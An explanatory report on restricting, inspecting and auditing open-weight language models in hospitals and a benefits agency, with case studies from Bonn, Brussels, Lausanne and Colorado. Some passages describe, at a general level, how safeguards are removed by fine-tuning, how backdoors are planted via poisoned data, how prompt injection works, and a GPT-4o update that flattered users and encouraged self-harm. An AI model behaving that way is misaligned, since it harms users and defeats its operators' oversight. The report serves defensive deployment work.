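# How organisations that run open-weight AI models can restrict them, inspect them and protect private data

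## What an organisation can control once it holds a model's weights

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Most people use one through a hosted service, where an app sends their text to the servers of the company that runs the model and returns an answer. With an open-weight model, the developer (the organisation that trained it) publishes the trained parameters online, and anyone may download them and run the model on their own computers. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that most of these models are not really open source, though people often call them that, because their developers publish neither the training code nor the datasets. Fully open models, which are rarer, also come with their data, code and training procedure.

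A local operator is an organisation, such as a hospital or benefits agency, that runs a downloaded model on infrastructure it controls. University Hospital Bonn runs a model that is cut off from the internet, and Colorado's unemployment agency trained and tested one on its own claims. A local operator can restrict what the model does and inspect its internal computation while it runs. If the training data are public, the operator can also search them for the source of a fault. How much it can do in each case depends on which parts of the model it holds.

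### The parts of a model

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise a patient's file before discharge. Software splits the file into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of a few thousand numbers. The model passes these lists through several dozen layers, and each layer multiplies and adds them using numbers fixed by training, called *weights*. The intermediate results are called *activations*. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the summary is complete. The model uses the same weights for every patient but computes new activations from each file.

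A model's weights are learned from *training data*. Training shows the model some text, measures how badly it predicted the next token, and adjusts the weights so that its prediction would have been slightly better. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of fully open Swiss models whose first generation learned from 15 trillion tokens.

*Fine-tuning* is the same procedure, applied after the original training to a much smaller set of examples. Our hospital might take two thousand old files, pair each with the summary a doctor wrote, and train the model on the pairs until its summaries resemble the doctors'.

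*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way to do this. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only small added matrices. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the model computes with

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and only A and B learn. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers, a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The hospital can keep A and B in a separate small file. If it deletes the file, it has the original model back.

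*Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on a smaller machine but loses some accuracy. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about a quarter of that at 4 bits. In *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, a viewpoint from August 2026, Nahm, Yin and colleagues estimate that the 4-bit version uses roughly 5 gigabytes when running, which a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold, and judge it good enough for structuring notes. For drafting clinical letters, they suggest a model with 14 to 17 billion weights and a workstation with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. They list Mistral Large 3 at 40 to 60 gigabytes, which is too little to hold the whole model even at 4 bits per weight. The model uses only 41 billion of its weights for any one token, and these take up about 20 gigabytes, but all 675 billion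 must be stored, which takes nearly 340 gigabytes.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. The hospital could record the activations for a thousand files, label each file by whether the patient takes a blood thinner, and fit a formula that uses the activations to estimate the probability that the patient takes one. The probe can then give an estimate for a new file before the model writes anything. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it in the summary.

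A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that needs no labels. It rewrites the activations as a long list of features, perhaps tens of thousands, with only a few active at a time, and is trained so that the original activations can be rebuilt from the list. People then look at which files activate a feature. One feature might respond to kidney disease and another to dosages, while many might have no pattern that anyone can identify.

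### Who can reach what

A customer of a hosted service sees only the input and output text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a hidden procedure between the two that may involve pre-processing, post-processing and more than one model.

| | Customer of a hosted model | Local operator, open-weight model | Local operator, fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
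| Weights | No access; can fine-tune only if the vendor sells that service | Can copy, change or delete them | The same, and can retrain from earlier stages, given enough computing power |
| Activations | No access | Can record and alter them | The same |
| Training data | Only examples the customer supplied | Usually only the operator's own fine-tuning examples | Can download and search the developer's data too |
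| Prompts | Pass through the vendor's servers, under contract | Can stay on the operator's machines | The same |
| Updates | The vendor decides when; fixes arrive by themselves | The operator decides; a fix arrives only if someone installs it | The same, and the operator can build its own successor |

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model depends on the vendor to keep both the fine-tuning service and the base model available. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and existing customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model, according to a company notice that a user posted to OpenAI's forum under the title *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

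An organisation that holds open weights can keep its copy of the model for as long as it likes, but it still depends on the developer for a better one. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns of a "dead end" for organisations that fine-tune one release after another and then find that the developer has stopped publishing or has changed the licence. They cannot use the weights alone to rebuild the model on a different mixture of data. A fully open model, whose training data is also published, makes this possible in principle, but few hospitals own the computers needed. The more practical benefit is that an organisation can search the training data. Xu and colleagues state that every dataset behind Apertus can be downloaded and audited, and fully open medical models offer the same for clinical text.

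### Restricting, inspecting, auditing

These tasks guard against different threats, which can come from an ordinary user, an insider with access to the weights, an outside attacker or the developer's own mistakes.

An organisation can restrict what a model does through scoping or capability suppression. Scoping makes the model answer only requests that belong to its job, so a model deployed to summarise files will not help a clerk with a tax return. Capability suppression changes the model's computation so that it performs worse at a chosen kind of task, even when it does not refuse. Both methods are aimed mainly at ordinary users. They also help against an outside attacker who can only send text, for instance by hiding instructions in a referral letter that the model will read. They do very little against an insider with access to the weights.

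An organisation can inspect a model during use by running probes, which are classifiers that read the model's activations, and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. This can catch a user or attacker who has got past the restriction, or a developer's mistake when it affects a patient's summary. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and an insider with administrator rights can switch it off.

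A training-data audit searches for examples that cause, or could cause, unsafe behaviour. It is the main defence against the developer's mistakes. It is also relevant to outside attackers, who can slip text into the training data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, and that any party along the way can introduce a backdoor. The operator's own fine-tuning examples are also worth auditing, since an attacker inside the organisation may have written some of them.

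An operator needs ordinary computer security against an insider who can overwrite the weights. This means giving few accounts write access, logging who uses them, and regularly checking that the file on the server is still the one the hospital approved.

### Why records stay in-house, and what a hosted service offers instead

American law does not require hospitals to run their own models. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches healthcare product line, signs up major US hospitals* explains that HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, requires providers and their business partners to keep patient data confidential, and that violations can bring fines in the millions of dollars. A hospital can comply with HIPAA while using a hosted model if the vendor signs a Business Associate Agreement, a contract that obliges the vendor to protect the data.

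Nahm and colleagues accept this and still argue for local models in much of dermatology. They say that a clinic under contract depends on the vendor's data policies and prices. Vendors also retire model versions within months, and each time the clinic has to validate its tools again. Leaks of some records would be especially harmful, such as photographs of sexually transmitted infections or whole-body images from which a patient could be recognised. They cite a British teledermatology platform that disclosed patients' photographs in 2021 without proper authorisation. Much of this also applies to a benefits agency, whose files hold names, identity numbers, wages and often medical details. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes among the benefits of open weights that organisations can run models where data must remain on specific premises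 or where there is no reliable connection.

Nahm and colleagues find that a workstation at around $3,500 costs roughly the same as two years of hosted subscriptions for four clinicians, at $30 to $60 per user per month. Their comparison leaves out the cost of someone to keep the workstation running, which could easily be the larger expense for a small practice.

The hosted alternative has also improved. In January OpenAI (2026) launched OpenAI for Healthcare, which offers a Business Associate Agreement, a choice of where data are stored, audit logs, customer-managed encryption keys, and a promise not to train on what hospitals send. It named Boston Children's Hospital, Cedars-Sinai and Memorial Sloan Kettering among its first customers, though The Decoder notes that the announcement does not specify how extensively they use it. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* excludes,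 for example, use of its coding program on the customer's own machines, and any third-party service that program contacts, so a hospital that wants the protection has to check whether each product is covered.

Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that builds software for public services, announced a partnership in May with Anthropic, the developer of the hosted model Claude. Their first tool answers caseworkers' questions about SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme. According to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026), a caseworker can ask how a change in income affects a client's benefits and get a plain answer with sources and suggested next steps, but the caseworker still decides eligibility. Such a question need not contain a name or case number, so the privacy problem is small. It would grow under the partners' next plans,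 which include reviewing eligibility documents and drafting letters to recipients.

A developer that hosts a model can also reverse a bad update. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues recount that the company went back to the previous version. It could not do this for gpt-oss, because other people hold copies of it on their own machines. An organisation that runs a model locally has to find out about a developer's mistake and then fix or replace the model itself.

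### What a local operator gives up in performance

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities as of October.

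I would not read four months as the figure for a clinic, and neither should a procurement officer.

The best open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters, far too many to run on a single workstation. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, compared public with private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open models and the frontier by almost a factor of two, though it notes that poor hosting of the open models may account for some of the difference. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail their open-weight peers.

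None of these figures is for summarising patients' files. The nearest evidence is a review of clinical information extraction. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) finds that proprietary models are better at complex reasoning and strict output formats, while open models are better for local control, auditing and cost. Many of the models in the studies it covers, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are several generations old.

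### Whoever can add a restriction can remove one

Anyone with the access needed to add a restriction can also remove it. Anyone who runs the software can disable a filter around the model, a step Casper and colleagues call trivial. Deleting a LoRA file removes any restriction stored in it. Further training can remove a restriction that was trained into the weights, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any model. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this, but according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse their techniques.

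Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues point to evidence that this happens with harmless, commonly used datasets. A hospital that trains its summariser only on old discharge letters may therefore end up with a model that refuses fewer requests than the one it downloaded, and will not know unless it tests the model again.

Most of this research is about developers who release a model publicly and strangers who then remove its safeguards on their own computers. A doctor using a hospital's own model, by contrast, reaches it through a text box, as a customer of a hosted model would, and cannot fine-tune it. A removable restriction can therefore still work for that doctor, provided that the hospital secures the server. An insider who steals an unmodified model gains nothing, because the same file is free to download. But a version the hospital has fine-tuned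 may have memorised passages from the patient files it was trained on, which are not available for download anywhere else.

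## How University Hospital Bonn isolated its model from the internet

University Hospital Bonn runs open-weight models on one server in its own data centre, as an official service for more than 10,000 employees. Staff may paste in patient records without removing the names first. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital built the service, whose approval it needed, and what happened when 22 radiologists used it for a week. The team assumed that an attacker had already got into some part of the software, and designed the service so that patient data should stay inside the hospital even if the model file or the code around it is malicious.

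### Why a local server can still leak

Strangers may be able to reach a hospital's own server from the internet, and software on the server may send data out.

Ollama is a popular free program for running models on one's own machine. By default it accepts connections only from that machine, but SentinelLABS explains in *Silent Brothers* that changing a single setting opens it to the whole internet. It also has no built-in login. Users have asked for one since October 2023, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), and the project's answer has been to put a proxy in front of Ollama.

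Many people who run open-weight models have not isolated them from the internet. LeakIX counted 12,269 exposed Ollama servers in February 2026. In April, insecurestack found about 25,000 using the search engine Shodan (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*), and AI Productivity reported that 30% were in the EU (*25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU*). SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 over 293 days. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the security firm Cyera put the number at roughly 300,000 in May.

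These figures differ partly because they count different things. SentinelLABS included every server that appeared at any point in 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once. A persistent core of 23,000 servers produced most of the activity, and insecurestack found a similar number in one snapshot. It is less clear how fast the number has grown. Cisco Talos found only 1,139 servers with the Shodan method in September 2025, which would mean a 22-fold rise in seven months. That figure was probably too low, because SentinelLABS was finding far more servers that same autumn. Nobody has published how many of these servers belong to hospitals or public agencies, and many are on home internet connections.

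Other programs have the same problem. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports that 320,102 model services were publicly accessible in April 2025. They ran on several programs, including vLLM, which Bonn uses.

An exposed server can leak private data as well as let outsiders use its computing power for free. In May 2026 Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that let anyone who could reach a server read parts of its memory with three web requests. According to NewMaxx, the data an attacker could get this way includes other users' conversations. Ollama had released a fix in February, but servers remain vulnerable until their operators install it.

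A server that outsiders cannot reach may still send data out. According to Nowak and colleagues, this could happen if the loading code that comes with a downloaded model contains hidden instructions, or if one of the many free software packages used with the model contains malware. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections would not stop either from sending data out.

### One request, from browser to model and back

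Suppose a radiologist in Bonn pastes in the findings from a CT scan and asks the model for a draft conclusion. Her browser connects over the hospital's internal network to a proxy, a program that receives requests and passes them on. The proxy sits in the first of three network zones. It accepts requests only from addresses on an allow list and requires a minimum version of the encryption standard TLS.

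The proxy passes the request to the second zone, which holds the chat interface (Open WebUI) and vLLM, the program that runs the model. Each program runs in a container, a package that gives it a limited view of the machine. The containers' network has no gateway, the router that would forward traffic to other networks. The proxy returns the model's answer to the radiologist.

Login needs an exception because the chat interface has to check the user's identity against the hospital's central directory. The third zone exists for such exceptions. It holds "airlocks", Nowak and colleagues' term for proxies that each connect to one approved service. The login airlock can reach only the directory's fixed address inside the hospital, and it checks the directory's certificate before sending anything.

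A firewall on the host, the machine that runs the containers, filters all traffic that leaves them. An attacker who takes over the chat interface can change settings inside its container, but would have to break out of the container and take control of the host to change the firewall's rules. To make this harder, the hospital runs the containers with reduced privileges, mounts much of their storage as read-only, and keeps passwords and encryption keys in memory instead of on disk.

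Automated tests check that the isolation still works. They try to contact public internet addresses from inside the containers and pass only if every attempt fails. They also compare the firewall's rules with the intended ones, look for open ports that should be closed, and confirm that the proxy rejects addresses that are not on its list. The hospital can rerun the tests after each software update, when a careless change would be most likely to break the isolation.

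A monitoring program does a similar check while the service is running. If a forbidden connection becomes possible, the program shuts the containers down, even if no data has left. Staff then can't use the service until someone repairs it.

If a model file did contain hidden code, the code would run when vLLM loaded the file, collect prompts and try to send them to an outside server. This would fail because there would be no gateway, and the firewall would also drop the traffic. The code could still corrupt the model's answers or copy patient data elsewhere on the same server. Isolation controls where data can go, but it does not affect whether an answer is right or stop an administrator from reading stored chats.

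The system passed all of its tests, and the monitoring recorded no breach during the pilot week. The tests are better evidence, since the monitoring would also have recorded no breach if nothing had tried to get out. The hospital has also published the whole deployment package, so other hospitals can inspect it and run the tests themselves. The package includes settings for smaller models that fit on a single consumer graphics card.

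Nowak and colleagues hope to use the same design for agents, which are models that carry out several steps on their own, such as querying a database and drafting a reply. They argue that an agent limited to internal clinical databases works with trusted data, so it is at less risk of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text. This seems a little optimistic, because hospital databases contain many letters from people outside the hospital. The block on outgoing traffic would still stop a hijacked agent from sending records out, but it wouldn't stop an agent with write permission from altering them.

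### What each approval required

Bonn's board of directors provided the money and the formal basis for running the system on clinical infrastructure. Four other bodies set conditions.

- The data protection officer asked for an assessment of the data flows and safeguards, and limited the storage of chats to 30 days.
- The information security officer required a live audit and a separate document on the architecture and access controls.
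- The works council, which represents employees in German workplaces, agreed on condition that the hospital would not collect usage statistics to monitor staff and that nobody would have to use the system.
- The compliance department required a course on AI before anyone could log in.

Employees must complete the course before they can log in to the chat interface. When an employee finishes, an administrator's process adds their account to a group in the hospital's central directory, and the interface admits only members of that group.

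If the works council's condition prevents the hospital from looking at how individuals use the model, the hospital is less likely to notice when someone relies heavily on the model for a task it often gets wrong.

None of these conditions restricts the topics the model will discuss, so an employee who has passed the course can still ask it for holiday tips and will probably get an answer.

### The July 2025 pilot

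For the pilot, the hospital ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its 671 billion weights would fill 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, but the server's eight Nvidia A100 graphics cards hold 640 gigabytes in total, so the hospital had to compress the model further.

For one week, the 22 radiologists, 17 of them residents (doctors still in specialist training), could use ten ready-made prompt templates whenever they thought one would help. In a survey afterwards, they rated each template they had used from 0 to 10 and reported whether they had seen no critical errors, one, or several. A critical error was an invented, missing or wrong statement that could harm a patient if nobody corrected it.

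| Template | Radiologists who reported on errors | Output quality (median) | Ease of editing (median) | Radiologists who saw critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Grammar and style | 13 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Guideline recommendations | 10 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Simplifying a report for patients | 7 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Follow-up report | 7 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Diagnosis coding (ICD-10) | 9 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 1 (a single error) |
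| Structuring a CT report | 5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1 (a single error) |
| Correcting and improving a report | 18 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 2 (one saw several) |
| Drafting an email | 5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Writing a conclusion from findings | 16 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3 (two saw several) |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is better at reworking a text than at producing something new, such as a conclusion. The quality ratings support this, though translation, the best-rated task, had only two users. The error reports are less clear. Two of the 18 people who used the model to correct reports, which is also a form of reworking, saw critical errors, compared with three of the 16 who used it to write conclusions. If one fewer person had seen critical errors in the conclusions, the two rates would be almost the same.

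The radiologists gave coding a median rating of 9 for potential but only 3.5 for time saved, because they had to check each suggested code, which took about as long as looking it up themselves.

They were happy with the system itself, giving it median scores of 10 for stability, 9 for usability and 7 for speed. The model typically began to respond after about three seconds and then wrote about 25 tokens per second. At that rate, a 300-token conclusion takes twelve seconds, plus the time the model spends reasoning. But the server never handled more than two requests at once, so the pilot is little evidence of how it would perform with 10,000 employees.

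### What a week of self-reported errors leaves out

The survey gives each radiologist the same weight, whether they used a template once or thirty times, so there is no way to work out how often the model made a critical error.

It also includes only the errors that a radiologist noticed. An omitted tumour is harder to spot than an invented one, because the reader has to compare the output with the source, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. A resident may also miss a mistake that a senior colleague would catch.

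Seven users are too few to rule out a fairly serious problem. If one in five users of the simplification template would encounter a critical error in a typical week, the chance that all seven would report none is 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

The study lasted only one week, and people may check less carefully once the novelty wears off and they have seen a month of good answers. It also had no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether the reports were better or worse than those radiologists write unaided. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, the single hospital and the lack of an independent expert panel. A stronger test would have experts check a random sample of reports against their sources, without knowing which ones the model had helped to write.

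### Brussels put a model inside the patient record

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, went further than Bonn in connecting its model to clinical data. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that doctors open from within Epic, the hospital's record system. It runs Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on a server that cost $400,000. Each time a doctor opens it, Epic issues a token that lets the assistant retrieve only the records that doctor is already allowed to see. The assistant adds the patient's medications, allergies and up to 20 recent documents to the doctor's question, and lists its sources with the answer.

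Saint-Luc's isolation is less strict than Bonn's, which allows exceptions only for addresses inside the hospital. At Saint-Luc, patient records stay on the hospital's network, but the assistant can also search administrative documents that the hospital keeps in Microsoft's cloud, through a secured gateway. Griot and colleagues state that no patient data leave by this route, but the search sends a numerical encoding of the query to the cloud index, so whether patient data stay inside depends partly on what goes into the query.

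In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians held 482 conversations with the assistant. Eighteen used it daily, and five gave up after trying it. Summaries and information retrieval each made up about 29% of the conversations, and a quarter were requests for possible diagnoses. The hospital then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, an average of 14 or 15 each. Just over half used it at least weekly.

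This is good evidence that hospital staff will use a local model if it is built into software they already have open, but poor evidence that its answers were right, because doctors in the pilot rated only 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. When doctors gave a reason for a complaint, it was most often that the answer had left something out, and one doctor pointed out that the assistant seemed unable to see pathology reports. The only reported hallucination was a remark that the team was considering palliative care, which was true but not written in the record. Feedback became even rarer after the wider launch, and Griot and colleagues recommend automated monitoring to make up for it.

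In March 2025, University Medicine Magdeburg in Germany launched a local platform that runs Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, a model with about 90 billion weights, on one graphics card. Two months later, Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues surveyed the 322 registered users and got 91 complete answers (*Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, 2026). Forty people said they saved at least half an hour a week. That is 44% of respondents but only 12% of registered users, and people who like a tool are probably more willing to fill in a survey about it. Twelve respondents complained of false answers, such as invented references.

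### Small models at complex tasks

Few hospitals can spend $400,000 on a server. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested models on cheaper hardware at Lausanne University Hospital. They used three old graphics cards to run six open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion weights on French patient records, without fine-tuning or examples in the prompt.

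The models were good at finding a fact in a long document. The researchers hid two sentences in discharge letters, one saying that a dinosaur was called Jackson and the other that Jackson was purple, and asked the models what colour the dinosaur was. The best model scored 99.8% on the F1 measure, which combines the share of the right answers that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

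The models did poorly on harder tasks. The best F1 score was 0.35 for detecting side effects of immune therapy in discharge notes and 0.34 for detecting personal details such as names and dates. A much smaller language model that the hospital had trained on 3,010 of its own labelled documents reached 0.94 on personal details. Clinicians rated none of the six models satisfactory on any aspect of diagnosis and treatment advice. For translation into English, three models satisfied the clinicians, but another invented content in 11 of 20 letters.

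Some of these scores may understate what the models can do. Five of the six models scored exactly zero for detecting names, which looks more like a formatting error than a failure to recognise names. The summarisation score measures word overlap with a reference text, so a good summary in different words scores lower. All six models are also at least a generation old. A hospital with similar hardware should still take the result seriously, and test any model on its own documents before relying on it.

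A trial in Mainz supports the same conclusion. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, ran two small models on an ordinary notebook for 17 cancer patients. The specialists made their own decision before looking at the models' advice. In one case, a model's advice included a scan finding that nobody had followed up, and the board changed its recommendation. But the specialists marked the advice as potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings for one model and 17% for the other.

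Larger local models may do much better. ICT&health's *On-premise medical AI nears cloud model performance* reports on a September 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which the best local model, Qwen-3.5, diagnosed about 90.0% of 551 cases correctly. GPT-5.2, a hosted model, reached 90.7%. The study used past cases from a database, covering seven conditions, so it does not show how either model would perform on a ward. It does suggest that Lausanne's results reflect small, older models more than local models in general.

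### Bonn's role under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as the developers and users of AI systems. Bonn's compliance department decided that the hospital was a deployer because it runs a model that another organisation trained. The hospital's preparations therefore focused on human oversight, telling people when text comes from AI, and training staff.

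A hospital that fine-tunes a model might worry about becoming the model's provider, with duties such as documenting how it was trained. The European Commission (2025) covers this in its guidelines on general-purpose models, a category that includes large language models. As the law firm Freshfields explains, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers will exceed this threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

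A worked example shows how far away the line is. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic operations needed for training at about

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Take a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, that a hospital fine-tunes on 100 million tokens of its own (about 50,000 letters of 2,000 tokens each):

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
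- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The fine-tuning uses 1/150,000 of the original computing power. To exceed the threshold, the hospital would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many as it has. LoRA would use somewhat less computing power. If the hospital did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, Freshfields notes that the threshold would instead be a third of 10²³ operations for a model without systemic risk. The fine-tuning would use about 1/7,000 of that.

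An organisation that modifies a model enough to count as a provider has provider duties only for its modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The news site PPC Land reports that the original developer remains responsible for the rest, unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. A hospital should therefore read the licence before it downloads a model.

Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Training on a hundred or fewer examples can undo a model's safeguards, and would take a tiny fraction of the computing power in the example above. If the hospital did this, it would still be a deployer under this test, even though its model would behave very differently from the one it downloaded.

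The one-third rule also covers only the model. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished tools that people build around models. Its definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name for its own use. A hospital that assembles its own assistant from a model, a chat interface and a link to patient records could therefore count as a provider even if it does no training. Bonn's conclusion may well be right for general text support, but it may not apply to another hospital's tool with a medical purpose.

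### When the high-risk duties begin

The strictest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and they have not started yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them this summer. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes access to essential public services. The original date was 2 August 2026.
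- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley gives the original date as 2 August 2027.

A tool that assesses people's eligibility for public benefits belongs in the Annex III group, but one that only corrects spelling in a caseworker's letter probably does not.

A hospital's regulatory duties depend largely on whether its tool counts as a medical device. Saint-Luc decided that its assistant did, so it notified the Belgian medicines agency of an in-house device in class IIa, a medium-risk category, and prepared in advance for the high-risk duties. Bonn defined its system as text support that makes no clinical decisions of its own. That description fits grammar correction and translation well, but is less apt for drafting a conclusion from a scan's findings, the task in which the most radiologists reported critical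 errors.

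## How Colorado's unemployment agency trained and tested a model on its own claims

Colorado's Department of Labor and Employment, which runs the state's unemployment insurance, worked with a Stanford University team to fine-tune open-weight models on past claims and then test them in a randomised trial. University Hospital Bonn, by contrast, did not train its model on patient records. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes Colorado's training and trial. Staff liked the resulting tool, but it saved them almost no time and did not improve their work on average.

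### The adjudicator's task

Americans who lose a job through no fault of their own can claim unemployment benefits if they earned enough beforehand. An official called an adjudicator reads the claimant's and the employer's accounts and decides the claim. If the employer agrees that it laid the person off, the adjudicator may not need to ask anything more. If the accounts conflict or leave something out, the adjudicator sends questions to one or both of them. This step, called fact-finding, can take weeks.

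If a nurse says she quit because her ward was understaffed and unsafe, the adjudicator might ask what happened, whether she complained, and what her employer did about it. An adjudicator who forgets one of these questions has to write again or decide without the answer. Many Colorado adjudicators keep their own spreadsheet of questions, which they copy and edit to fit each claim. New staff take a long time to learn which questions to ask.

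The Stanford team chose to work on fact-finding, which includes deciding what to ask a claimant, after watching adjudicators do it. The US Department of Labor, which took part in the project, had planned to use the model for work that leaves less room for judgement. Zeichner, Perez and colleagues wrote in the department's announcement that the model would help with "non-discretionary" work, such as sorting out which claims need more fact-finding.

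### Why the team used open-weight models

The agencies required all claims data to stay in an environment that Colorado controlled. This ruled out sending claims to a hosted model, so the team considered only models that it could download, fine-tune and run there. The environment was a secure cloud service, whereas Bonn used a server in its own data centre. Colorado controlled access to the environment but presumably relied on a cloud company for the hardware.

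The team did all its training and analysis inside this environment and exported results but not claimants' records. The data covered more than 3.3 million job-separation issues from January 2022 onwards and included claimants' demographic details and the reasons adjudicators gave for their decisions.

Few other agencies may be able to copy Colorado's trial. Magesh and colleagues say they chose Colorado because it already had a suitable environment and its managers were willing to lend staff.

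### Turning old questionnaires into training examples

The team wanted a model that would take a claim and a short instruction, such as "Ask about the incident that occurred with the manager on Jan. 11", and draft the questions. Colorado's records contained the claims and the questions, but no instructions, because adjudicators had always written the questions themselves. The team had to work backwards:

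1. **Choose the examples.** Managers named the adjudicators they considered among the most experienced, and the team used only claims that these people had handled.
2. **Generate the missing instructions.** Three larger open-weight models (Llama-3 70B, Qwen 32B and Cohere's Command R) read each claim with its real questions and wrote an instruction that could have led to them. Each prompt included three sample instructions, picked at random from 20 that the team had written by hand. A high "temperature" setting made the models' wording more varied.
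3. **Revise the old questions.** Adjudicators in a hurry had left some questions vague or ungrammatical. Llama-3 70B rewrote them to be clearer, more specific and closer to the instruction. The team wanted the content to stay the same.
4. **Fine-tune a small model.** Llama-3 8B learned to produce the revised questions from the claim and the instruction, using 46,000 examples and one graphics card.

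The team used LoRA, with 16 columns in the added matrix B and 16 rows in A.

A second fine-tuned Llama-3 8B suggests topics from the claim alone. For its training data, the larger models listed the topics that the old questions covered, and people checked and corrected the lists.

Step 1 uses experience as a stand-in for quality. The managers chose people rather than questionnaires, so the examples could still include a careless questionnaire by a good adjudicator. They could also reflect a bad habit that many experienced adjudicators share, such as being too suspicious of people who quit over childcare. Step 3 would improve the grammar of a question shaped by that suspicion but leave the suspicion in place. The team could also have kept only examples where the decision passed a quality audit or survived an appeal, though neither check would catch every poor question.

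### What the tool lets an adjudicator do

The adjudicator sees both sides' accounts on one screen and decides whether to question the claimant, the employer, both or neither. The first model suggests topics such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator selects some and can type further instructions. The second model then drafts the questions, each in its own box, and the adjudicator can edit them, delete them or add more.

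Neither model recommends whether to pay the claim, and a person must finalise the questionnaire before anything is sent. This limits the harm the models can do, but the limit comes mainly from the design of the screen. The instruction box accepts any text, and the training examples showed the model how to write questions about claims but included none of rejecting other requests.

### The trial

Eight adjudicators each worked for two consecutive weeks, one with the tool and one without it, in random order. This crossover design compares each adjudicator with themselves, so it suits a small trial in which some adjudicators are much better than others.

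The team drew 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs, leaving out any that the participants had originally worked on. It assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. That would have produced 800 drafts, but one adjudicator was promoted midway, so the team collected 788.

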